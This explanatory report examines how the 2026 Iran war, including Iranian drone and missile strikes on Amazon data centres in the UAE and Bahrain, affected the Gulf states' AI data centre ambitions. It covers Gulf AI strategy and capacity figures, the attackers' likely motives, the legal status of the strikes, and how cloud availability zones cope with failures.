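# The Iran War and the Gulf States' AI Data Centre Plans

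## What the Gulf states set out to build

The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. In the years before 2026, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain tried to use some of their oil and gas wealth to build a business selling computing power to the world, mainly for artificial intelligence. The biggest plans dated from May 2025. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which lies across the water from the Gulf states. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), these were the first military attacks to hit and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres.

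Most of the data centre capacity that made headlines in 2025 was planned but not built, and how much the war put at risk depends on what already existed.

### Data centres, megawatts and the two kinds of AI work

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere, and the equipment that connects and cools them. *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, a Down To Earth article on the work of the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that servers use about 60 per cent of the electricity, storage and networking about 5 per cent each, and cooling 7 to 30 per cent, depending on the site's efficiency. In an AI data centre, the racks hold specialised chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel and draw a lot of power in a small space.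 The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a single advanced rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households.

For this reason the industry measures data centres by the electrical power their equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Floor space is a poor measure because one rack may use many times the power of another. Owners replace the chips every few years, but the power supply stays and limits how many chips can run at once. An ordinary data centre uses 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA, while a large AI site can use more than 100 MW, or as much electricity over a year as about 100,000 households.

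Estimates of what a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs differ widely. Alexander (2026) puts it at $10–20 billion or more in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute that he first finished just before the fighting began. Soliman (2026) puts it at $30–50 billion in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. The estimates probably differ because of how much of the chip cost each one includes.

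Most organisations rent their computing, and the largest companies that rent it out, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Alexander groups Meta with these three and estimates that the four run about a third of the world's data centre capacity. Hyperscalers sell their services by cloud region, a geographic area served by several data centres. Customers in a country without a region have to send their data abroad or do without the services. In new markets, hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres rather than own them, according to a report by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal that Hancock cites. This gave Gulf companies an opportunity to build data centres and lease them to American tenants.

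AI companies need data centres for training and inference. To train a model, thousands of chips process an enormous body of text or images for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. No user is waiting for a response during training, so it can be done wherever there is power. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Distance matters for inference because every request has to travel to the data centre and back. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip between Mumbai and the Gulf, roughly 2,000 km apart, takes at least 20 milliseconds. A round trip between Mumbai and Virginia, 13,000 km apart, takes at least 130. Soliman gives working figures of 25–40 milliseconds for the Gulf and 150–200 for the American east coast.

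He treats that difference as decisive for inference in general, which seems too strong. It matters for the uses Alexander names, which are live translation, video games and guiding a vehicle, but a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply gains little from saving a tenth of a second. Still, AI work was shifting towards inference, which favoured the Gulf. The consultancy BCG expects inference to account for more than 81 per cent of AI's power use in data centres by 2030.

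### Cheap energy, state capital and early strategies

The Gulf states' first advantage was cheap electricity. Electricity is the main running cost of an AI data centre, and most Gulf electricity comes from domestic gas, which governments have traditionally sold to power producers well below the market price. Solar and wind power had become cheaper still. Alexander cites a 1.4 GW Saudi solar project from October 2025 at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest solar price on record, and a wind project from the same round at 1.3 cents, a record low for wind. The UAE also had the region's only nuclear plant, the 5.6 GW Barakah station.

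Speed may have attracted foreign builders as much as price did. In parts of Europe and the United States, developers faced full grids, slow permits and local opposition, which had blocked or delayed dozens of American projects. In the Gulf, state-owned companies control most of the power supply and political protest is rare. Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, Masdar, broke ground in October 2025 on a 5.2 GW solar plant with a very large battery and planned to finish it in 2027. The plant was originally meant to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but the emirate reassigned most of its output to data centres.

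The Gulf's heat offsets some of the advantage of cheap power. Engineers measure a site's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity it uses divided by what its computers use. Alexander gives an average of about 1.8 for the Gulf and 1.54 worldwide. For every 100 MW of computing, a typical Gulf site draws 180 MW and a typical site elsewhere 154 MW, so Gulf power has to be about 14 per cent cheaper for the two electricity bills to match. With prices like those above, that was not hard to achieve. Water is a more difficult problem. According to Barakat's *Saudi Arabia data center market*, Saudi data centres reportedly needed 15 billion litres in 2024, and the country relies on costly desalination.

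The second part of the bet was money. Alexander estimates that Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which are state investment funds financed mostly by oil and gas revenue, manage more than $5 trillion. The states could pay for construction at home themselves. Soliman reports that in many of the agreements, the Gulf side provides the project capital as an inducement, so the hyperscaler takes on much less risk than if it built alone.

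The funds also bought stakes in the AI companies, which badly needed cash. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries. In 2025 he told his staff that the Middle East held "easily $100B or more" and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Anthropic then took money from Qatar's sovereign fund and from Abu Dhabi. Companies that took Gulf investment also tended to become customers for Gulf data centres. An Abu Dhabi fund invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and OpenAI became a partner in Abu Dhabi's largest data centre project the next year. Saudi Arabia paid $3 billion for a stake in Elon Musk's xAI, which had agreed to a 500 MW project in the kingdom. By September 2026 Humain, the Saudi state AI company, had made this link an explicit condition of its planned venture fund, which would back only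 companies that used Saudi data centres or based staff in the country. Soliman told Hancock that this was industrial policy in the form of venture capital.

The governments themselves added coordination and a guaranteed first customer. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* reports that one national plan could cover energy, land, permits and finance, which in most countries means years of dealing with separate authorities. Governments also moved their own work to the cloud, and some required certain data to stay in the country. PwC's *Data and projections* gives the example of Saudi rules on the local storage of personal and financial data. A cloud company that wanted a Saudi bank as a client had good reason to put servers in the kingdom. Saudi Arabia also offered economic zones that allow full foreign ownership and let investors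 take all their profits home.

Alexander, who is generally optimistic about the Gulf, concedes that rule by a few people can lead to capital going into unproductive projects and to sudden policy reversals. The six states also had no common plan and were trying to attract many of the same American companies.

### From strategy papers to national companies

The UAE moved first, in October 2017, when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, launched a national AI strategy. It aimed to make the country "a major hub for developing AI techniques and legislation", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). That year he also appointed the world's first minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, a move some people mocked as premature.

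The UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* gives only weak support to later accounts, including Tom's Hardware's, that trace the data centre boom back to it. Its eight objectives concern using AI in public services, energy, transport, tourism and health, training staff, and offering incentives for foreign AI firms to open offices. It estimates that AI could add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the country's output. It sets no target for computing capacity, and the "infrastructure" in its seventh objective is a system for sharing government data. In 2017 the UAE wanted to use AI well, and its ambition to house the world's AI computing came only after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 had sharply increased demand for chips and power.

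Bahrain, the smallest of the six Gulf states, is the clearest early case of policy attracting a hyperscaler. In 2017 it adopted a "Cloud First" policy, under which public bodies consider rented cloud services before buying their own machines. This promised a cloud company steady business from the day it opened, and in 2019 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, opened the Gulf's first hyperscale data centre in Bahrain.

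In the UAE, G42 was responsible for building the data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, founded the Abu Dhabi company in 2018, and it develops AI models and applications and runs cloud services. G42 had recently acquired Khazna, which builds data centres and leases them to others, when the American investment firm Silver Lake (2021) bought a stake in G42. MEED's *UAE telco sells $2.2bn Khazna Data Centre stake* reports that Khazna then absorbed the data centres of the Emirati telecoms group e& and grew from 40 MW in 2020 to more than 300 MW by the end of 2023. No other Gulf company had delivered comparable capacity, and Khazna now operates most of the UAE's data centres.

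AI soon needed more capital than G42 could raise. In March 2024 Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology created MGX, an investment company with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners. G42's announcement, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, named AI infrastructure, chips, and AI models and applications as the company's three fields. Alexander gives its target as a $100 billion portfolio. Sheikh Tahnoon, who already chaired both G42 and the council, also became chairman of MGX. Having one man in charge of policy, construction and funding helps explain how fast Abu Dhabi could close a deal.

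Saudi Arabia set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority in 2019 and published a national strategy in 2020. It did not launch its national AI company, Humain, until 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) sets out a remit that ranges from data centres and cloud services to Arabic language models and includes bringing together the kingdom's scattered data centre projects. Humain later took over the authority's Arabic model and merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company.

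Qatar had an AI strategy by 2019 but did not launch a company, Qai, until December 2025, as a subsidiary of its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. Within days, Qai and the Canadian-rooted asset manager Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture. Kuwait, about as rich as its neighbours, had no AI strategy until 2024 and little data centre capacity. Alexander takes this as a sign that leadership mattered more than resources. One country is weak evidence, though a lack of gas or money does not easily explain why Kuwait lagged.

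### What stood and what was only announced

At the end of 2024 the Gulf had about 1 GW of data centre capacity installed or under construction, according to the Gulf Data Centre Association, an industry body. PwC, using the association's numbers, reports that 648 MW was installed in 2024 and that sites under construction were due to bring the total to nearly 1 GW. The larger figure is often cited as if all of it were running. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40 per cent of the total, and Qatar had 10 per cent. Most of the capacity served ordinary cloud computing.

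The plans announced in May 2025 were much larger. On 15 May, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5 GW data centre site. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The two governments reserved the computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, which could use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. For comparison, Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* put the world's AI data centre capacity at less than 25 GW.

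Saudi Arabia's figures came from Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, who told the *Financial Times* that the company would have 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of about $77 billion, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. The 2034 figure has since changed. *Saudi AI firm Humain unveils 6 gigawatt data centre plan* (Saba and Ramadan, 2025) reported that Amin spoke of approximately 6 GW in October 2025, and by September 2026 the company's wording was "over 6 GW".

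Together the Abu Dhabi campus and the 6.6 GW target came to 11.6 GW, about 18 times what the Gulf had installed in 2024. The construction industry had never worked at close to that pace. According to MEED's *GCC's top five data centre projects*, the Gulf states awarded data centre building contracts worth an average of $1.2 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. That is roughly the price of one large gas-fired power station. Humain's $77 billion equals more than sixty years of such contracts, though the comparison is rough because a building contract would not normally cover the chips.

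| Capacity or project | Figure | Status before the war |
|---|---|---|
| All Gulf states, 2024 | 648 MW | Installed (PwC) |
| All Gulf states, end of 2024 | about 1 GW | Installed plus under construction (Alexander) |
| Khazna, end of 2023 | over 300 MW | Built (MEED) |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction; first 200 MW due in 2026 (Alexander) |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | 4 GW | Announced, with no date (Alexander) |
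| Humain, 2030 | 1.9 GW | Company target (EnterpriseAM) |
| Humain, 2034 | 6.6 GW | Company target (EnterpriseAM) |

Even the figures for finished buildings need careful reading. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) counts 68 MW in operation in 2021 and 440 MW in 2025, and its *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) reports more than 467 MW for the first quarter of 2026. Barakat's market estimate for early 2025 was only 222 MW, so the two sets of figures must cover different things. In January 2026 the kingdom launched Hexagon, a government data centre in Riyadh with a capacity of "up to 480 megawatts", according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia enters global race for hyperscale data centers* (2026). That is more than the ministry's total for the whole country a few weeks later. Unless the ministry's total excludes government sites, most of Hexagon's 480 MW was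 capacity for future expansion.

Other plans were even less definite. The Saudi developer DataVolt signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5 GW site at Oxagon, the Red Sea part of the planned city of Neom, with a first phase due by 2028. Dayanand reported in *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets* that Khazna's plan to add more than 1 GW by 2030 included sites in Saudi Arabia and Italy. Alexander infers "several GW" for Qatar from the size of the Qai venture. However, Brookfield (2025) announced the amount of money but no capacity figure, and some of the money was for projects outside Qatar.

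The parts of the programme due soonest were comparatively small, and many were due in 2026. Humain's first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were due to open in the second quarter with up to 100 MW, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Its joint venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco was to start with another 100 MW that year. AWS and Microsoft both planned to open their first Saudi cloud regions in 2026, and G42 and its partners were aiming to open the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in the third quarter, according to the schedule Informa Connect lists.

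## The war and Iran's attacks on data centres

### The war from February to December 2026

ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the American and Israeli strikes that opened the war on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at neighbouring countries the same day. By 1 March the UAE's defence ministry had counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones aimed at the country, according to Good Morning America (2026). The ministry said it had intercepted most of them, but even a small share of more than 700 weapons could do serious damage.

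Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that is the only sea route out of the Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through it. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity.

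A first ceasefire was in force by 13 May, when Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) discussed what the truce had left unresolved. The Strait of Hormuz stayed largely closed. On 17 June President Trump signed an interim deal with Iran, which took effect the next day. Tankers sailed through the strait again and the United States lifted its naval blockade of Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). Negotiators had 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme. Ships would pay no fees during that time, but Iran said it would issue permits and direct traffic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*, Edward Fishman describes the deal as mainly about Hormuz, with Washington giving sanctions relief in return for safe passage.

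The deal broke down within three weeks, largely over who controlled the strait. Iran attacked several commercial ships that had not followed its procedures, and the United States struck back. In late June the two sides agreed to stop these attacks, an American official said in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. On 7 July the United States attacked Iran again and restored its sanctions on Iranian oil sales. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that runs its missile and drone campaigns, fired at American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait. On 11 July, Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that Trump considered the ceasefire finished but would keep talking.

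Oman and Qatar tried to broker a compromise in late July. Eichner and Ben Ari (2026), in *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*, reported that Iran still insisted on ships using a route under its control. A new truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February, both of which brought only temporary pauses. American and Iranian strikes resumed around the start of September, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

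The United States and Iran had still not reached a settlement by early December. International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag* (2026) reported that on 3 November a senior Iranian official, Mohsen Rezaei, said Washington had not met Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the American blockade was back in force and had redirected 163 commercial vessels by 3 December, and that Iran said several tankers had hit mines in the strait that week. On 7 December ABC News described the talks as stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks of the war. Britain's maritime monitoring service had logged six incidents involving tankers since 4 December and classed five of them as attacks.

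### The strikes of 1 and 2 March

AWS posted notices on its status page as its Gulf data centres failed. News reports and later analyses disagree about when the attacks happened and which sites Iran hit directly. The notices are better evidence because AWS operated the sites and recorded times.

404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes the first notice, which says that "objects" struck a data centre in the UAE at about 4:30 am Pacific time on 1 March (4:30 pm in the UAE), causing sparks and a fire. But Responsible Statecraft and *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, both put the UAE strikes before dawn. They probably mistook Pacific time for local time, unless drones hit the second UAE site many hours before the first.

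Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a status-monitoring company's copy of the AWS notices, shows the first errors in Bahrain the next morning, at 05:56 UTC (8:56 am local time) on 2 March. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by an Amazon customer, gives the date as 1 March, which it still was on the American west coast. The time difference explains some of the conflicting dates, but RUSI's statement that all three sites suffered damage on the same morning does not fit the AWS notices.

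AWS at first called the Bahrain failure a "localized power issue". About 18 hours later it attributed the damage in Bahrain and the UAE to drone strikes. It said two sites in the UAE had been "directly struck" and a drone had hit "in close proximity" to a data centre in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and in some cases water from firefighting added to the damage. Two of the UAE region's three availability zones were badly impaired. An availability zone is one or more data centres that a cloud company keeps separate from the others in a region, so that one failure should not stop the whole region.

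Several accounts of what happened at the Bahrain site differ from AWS's. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that Iranian drones or missiles struck all three data centres, while RUSI attributes the Bahrain damage to debris. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, identifies the weapons used in the UAE as Shahed 136 drones, which explode on impact. It does not determine whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. The UAE strikes are therefore much stronger evidence than the Bahrain strike that Iran deliberately targeted data centres in March. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target for this type of drone.

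### Later attacks on Bahrain

There is less evidence about events after the first days of March, partly because AWS announced on 3 March that it would send further updates directly to affected customers.

AWS's Bahrain region suffered another disruption later that month. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* credits Reuters with the first report, which linked the disruption to drone activity, and notes that the AWS dashboard listed no new event. News of the disruption is generally dated 24 March, but it probably started the day before, because an entry in Alkira's log posted at 02:01 UTC on 24 March lists a further Bahrain zone as failing at 13:07 UTC. These reports do not establish that a drone hit another data centre, since damage to a power supply or a network link could have the same effect.

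An Iranian strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

The July attacks came after the interim deal collapsed, and this time Iran announced them. The IRGC said it had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, as w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported on 22 July. Iranian state media said the weapons were cruise missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The IRGC then released detailed satellite pictures of damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar.

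Bloomberg checked the claim against images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, these images show damage at both sites that matches the Iranian pictures in place and time, but they are too coarse to show how bad it was. Iran did hit the two sites, but only its own evidence supports the claim that it destroyed them. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the Askar site and hosts AWS equipment there, according to ICT Business, so the building is not strictly Amazon's.

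The conflict monitor ACLED dates the Askar strikes to 18 and 21 July and a strike on Zallaq to 24 July. CFi.CN's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same findings, also reports an attack on Zallaq on 22 July.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Attack or disruption | Public position of AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS data centres, UAE | Direct drone hits | Confirmed |
| 2 March | AWS data centre, Bahrain | Damage from a drone strike nearby | Confirmed |
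| 23–24 March | AWS region, Bahrain | Further disruption, reportedly from drone activity | No new event on its dashboard |
| 1 April | Amazon site, Bahrain | Reported strike | Declined to comment |
| 18 and 21 July | Batelco data centre hosting AWS, Askar, Bahrain | Strikes, with damage visible from space | Declined to comment |
| 24 July, and 22 July in one account | Amazon data centre, Zallaq, Bahrain | Strikes, with damage visible from space | Declined to comment |

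### Threats against other companies

After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC considered legitimate targets. CSIS counts 29 targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, belonging to companies including AWS, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and the military software company Palantir. RUSI also names IBM and says the list included offices as well as technical infrastructure, so not all 29 targets were data centres.

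The threats continued through the spring. Later in March the IRGC declared that American technology companies and the facilities they owned or used in the Gulf were "legitimate military targets", according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. The facilities they used would include buildings that Gulf companies own and lease to American tenants, which is the central arrangement in the Abu Dhabi plan. Responsible Statecraft reports that an IRGC target list also included G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading that plan and one of only two non-American firms on the list. On 31 March the IRGC again threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, one day before the reported strike in Bahrain.

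In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported. The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. An attack on the base could therefore damage the campus even if Iran never acted on its threat.

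### Why Iran chose these targets

Iran's main stated reason for the strikes is that Amazon helps its enemies to fight. In March, Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked the sites to identify their role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". In July, an IRGC spokesperson called the Bahrain sites "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", as Fattah and colleagues report. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* gives a more specific version of this reason, that Amazon hosts the American military's use of AI. Iran also described the July strikes as retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran.

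The explanation given in March makes little sense as stated, because attacking a data centre is a poor way to find out what it is used for. RUSI suggests that the IRGC may have hoped to see some effect on American or Israeli forces but could not have counted on one. RUSI also considers it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether either military used the sites.

Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI see economic pressure as another likely motive. The Gulf states had promoted themselves to foreign companies as a safe place to invest, and a burning data centre damaged that reputation at very little cost to Iran. Hitting any foreign company's building might have had this effect, but American technology companies also drive much of the growth in the US stock market, which matters to Trump. The attacks also used up the Gulf's expensive air defence missiles. Jarnecki and Sylvia also suggest a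 psychological motive, because people far from the fighting feel the war when banking and payment apps stop working. They add that a junior commander acting on his own could have chosen the targets.

Economic pressure is the motive that best fits the whole series of attacks. It explains the strikes in July and does not depend on Iran knowing what ran on the servers. CFi.CN reports that Amazon had told customers in April that its Bahrain data centres were unavailable and that they should restore their data elsewhere. By July there was probably little military or civilian computing left there to interrupt, but pictures of the damage could still frighten investors. Iran published those pictures itself, which is consistent with this motive. There is a separate dispute over whether the Gulf states would have avoided the attacks by keeping more distance from Washington.

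### What is known about military use

Amazon's work as a company for the American military is well documented. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to supply the Defense Department with cloud computing. RUSI reports that AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military analysis and targeting. Alhurra reports that the US government has acknowledged using Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude for decision-making in the war. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS and that it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Amazon also supplies cloud services to the Israeli military.

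It is much less clear that any of this work took place in the buildings Iran hit. Just Security found no public evidence that American or other forces used the Gulf sites. Such use is also less likely because American rules require cloud contractors to keep Defense Department data inside the United States or on the department's own premises, unless an authorised official approves an exception. The three Amazon sites were not on American bases.

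CSIS states that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. Responsible Statecraft makes almost the same claim, citing as evidence that American forces used Claude in the war and that Claude runs on AWS. This does not show that data centres in the Gulf processed the targeting data, because AWS runs data centres in many countries and a customer in the United States can use Claude without any of the work passing through Bahrain or the UAE.

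Military use of the Gulf sites is still possible. Just Security notes that armed forces often want computing close to the fighting, because delay matters in fast operations, and concludes that any military use of the sites was more likely to be for running AI than for storing data. The argument about delay is stronger for guiding a weapon than for the intelligence assessments and target identification that Responsible Statecraft attributes to Claude, where an extra tenth of a second would hardly matter. The Israeli military has reportedly kept data in a commercial data centre abroad, storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. Iran therefore had some reason to be suspicious of commercial data centres in general, but no public evidence supports that suspicion for the Gulf sites.

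### Whether the law of war permits such strikes

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. The written definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined it, but the same rule binds them as customary law, which rests on the accepted practice of states. As Just Security explains, an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

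- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a data centre counts as a military objective depends on how the armed forces use it now and how they will use it. The particular building has to serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. A data centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify. One that only stores personnel files for the US Army Corps of Engineers' civilian park rangers would not. Nor would one that helped train a military AI model in the past but has no further part in running it.

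Backup copies complicate the second condition, because destroying one copy of a military's data gains the attacker less if there are others elsewhere. Just Security argues that the advantage would still be definite, but so small that it could justify only limited harm to civilians.

An attacker must establish what a target is before striking it. The prevailing view is that, in case of doubt, the attacker must treat the object as civilian, and an attack based on too little information is unlawful as an indiscriminate attack. Iran's explanation from March therefore damages its case, because it implies that the IRGC struck the data centres to learn what they did. RUSI notes that checking beforehand is difficult in practice, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work runs, and they can move that work between regions.

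The sites would be "dual-use", serving both soldiers and civilians, if American forces did use them. Few dispute that the whole of such a building becomes a military objective. An attack is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to limit that harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of the building counts as civilian harm.

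The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers, such as those of banks and shops, in a data centre that also does military work, at least where nobody could hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view, Iran could destroy the whole data centre if even some of its servers did military work, though it would still have to consider people in the building and any civilian property nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the civilian servers do count. Iran would then have had to weigh their loss and consider whether a cyberattack or a strike on one part of the building could have achieved the same result. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object" at all, and so whether the loss of civilian records counts in addition to the damage to the machines.

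This test does not clearly cover the wider effects of an outage. Just Security would count indirect harm if it leads to death, injury or physical damage, so a failed hospital system might count but a failed food delivery app would not. RUSI defines civilian harm more broadly, to include outages and lost data, and concludes that military use of the sites would not necessarily have justified the attacks.

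On the public evidence, the March strikes on the UAE sites were probably unlawful, because nothing shows that the sites served a military purpose or that Iran had good grounds to think so. The legal case for the July strikes looks even weaker, because any military advantage had to exist at the time of the attack, and Amazon had told its customers months earlier that the Bahrain region was unavailable. Retaliation for Darkhovin does not strengthen Iran's case either, since it has no bearing on what the data centres were used for.

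American and Israeli forces may also have attacked data centres. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the nonprofit Holistic Resilience as reporting that their strikes hit at least two in Tehran. The evidence for this is slight, though RUSI also refers to physical attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure. Such strikes would not excuse Iran's, because the same rules bind every side regardless of who started the war. But the American and Israeli position on dual-use buildings would give Iran more freedom than any other to attack a data centre in the Gulf, if it could show that even part of the site served the military.

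## How the strikes cut off cloud services and destroyed data

### How a cloud region copes with ordinary failures

Data centres lose power, flood and catch fire often enough that cloud companies plan for it. AWS does this by splitting each region into availability zones. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, a technical guide, the zones in a region are up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart. Each has its own generators and cooling equipment and takes electricity from its own substation. AWS also updates the software in different zones at different times, so a faulty update should not stop them all.

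The zones cannot be much further apart because distance slows the copying of data between them. A bank that must not lose any transactions keeps identical copies of its database in two zones, and the database confirms a payment only after both zones have stored it. Over 100 km, the signal takes about a millisecond to travel there and back. If the second copy were in Frankfurt, roughly 5,000 km from Dubai, confirming each payment would take at least 50 milliseconds, which would slow down a busy database.

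A customer's protection depends on what it rents. Virtual servers, which are shares of a physical machine that behave like separate computers, run in a single zone that the customer chooses. They fail when that zone fails, as AWS's *Zonal services* explains, and so do their disks. To keep running, a customer has to pay for a second set in another zone. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Virtual Private Cloud* describes how applications and databases can then switch between zones automatically. Other services cover the whole region. The most important is S3, AWS's file storage, which AWS designed to survive the complete loss of one zone.

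A customer can also keep a copy in another region. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, explains that each region runs its own full set of services, so one region can stand in for another. But *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) points out that AWS customers are responsible for their own remote backups. These cost extra, and customers who want to switch over quickly must also keep servers ready in the second region.

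### Why an attack defeats the design

If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0297%. The chance that all three fail is 0.0001%. Two or more zones therefore fail in about 0.03% of years, or once in roughly 3,400 years. The region would stop even less often, because the second zone would have to fail before AWS had repaired the first.

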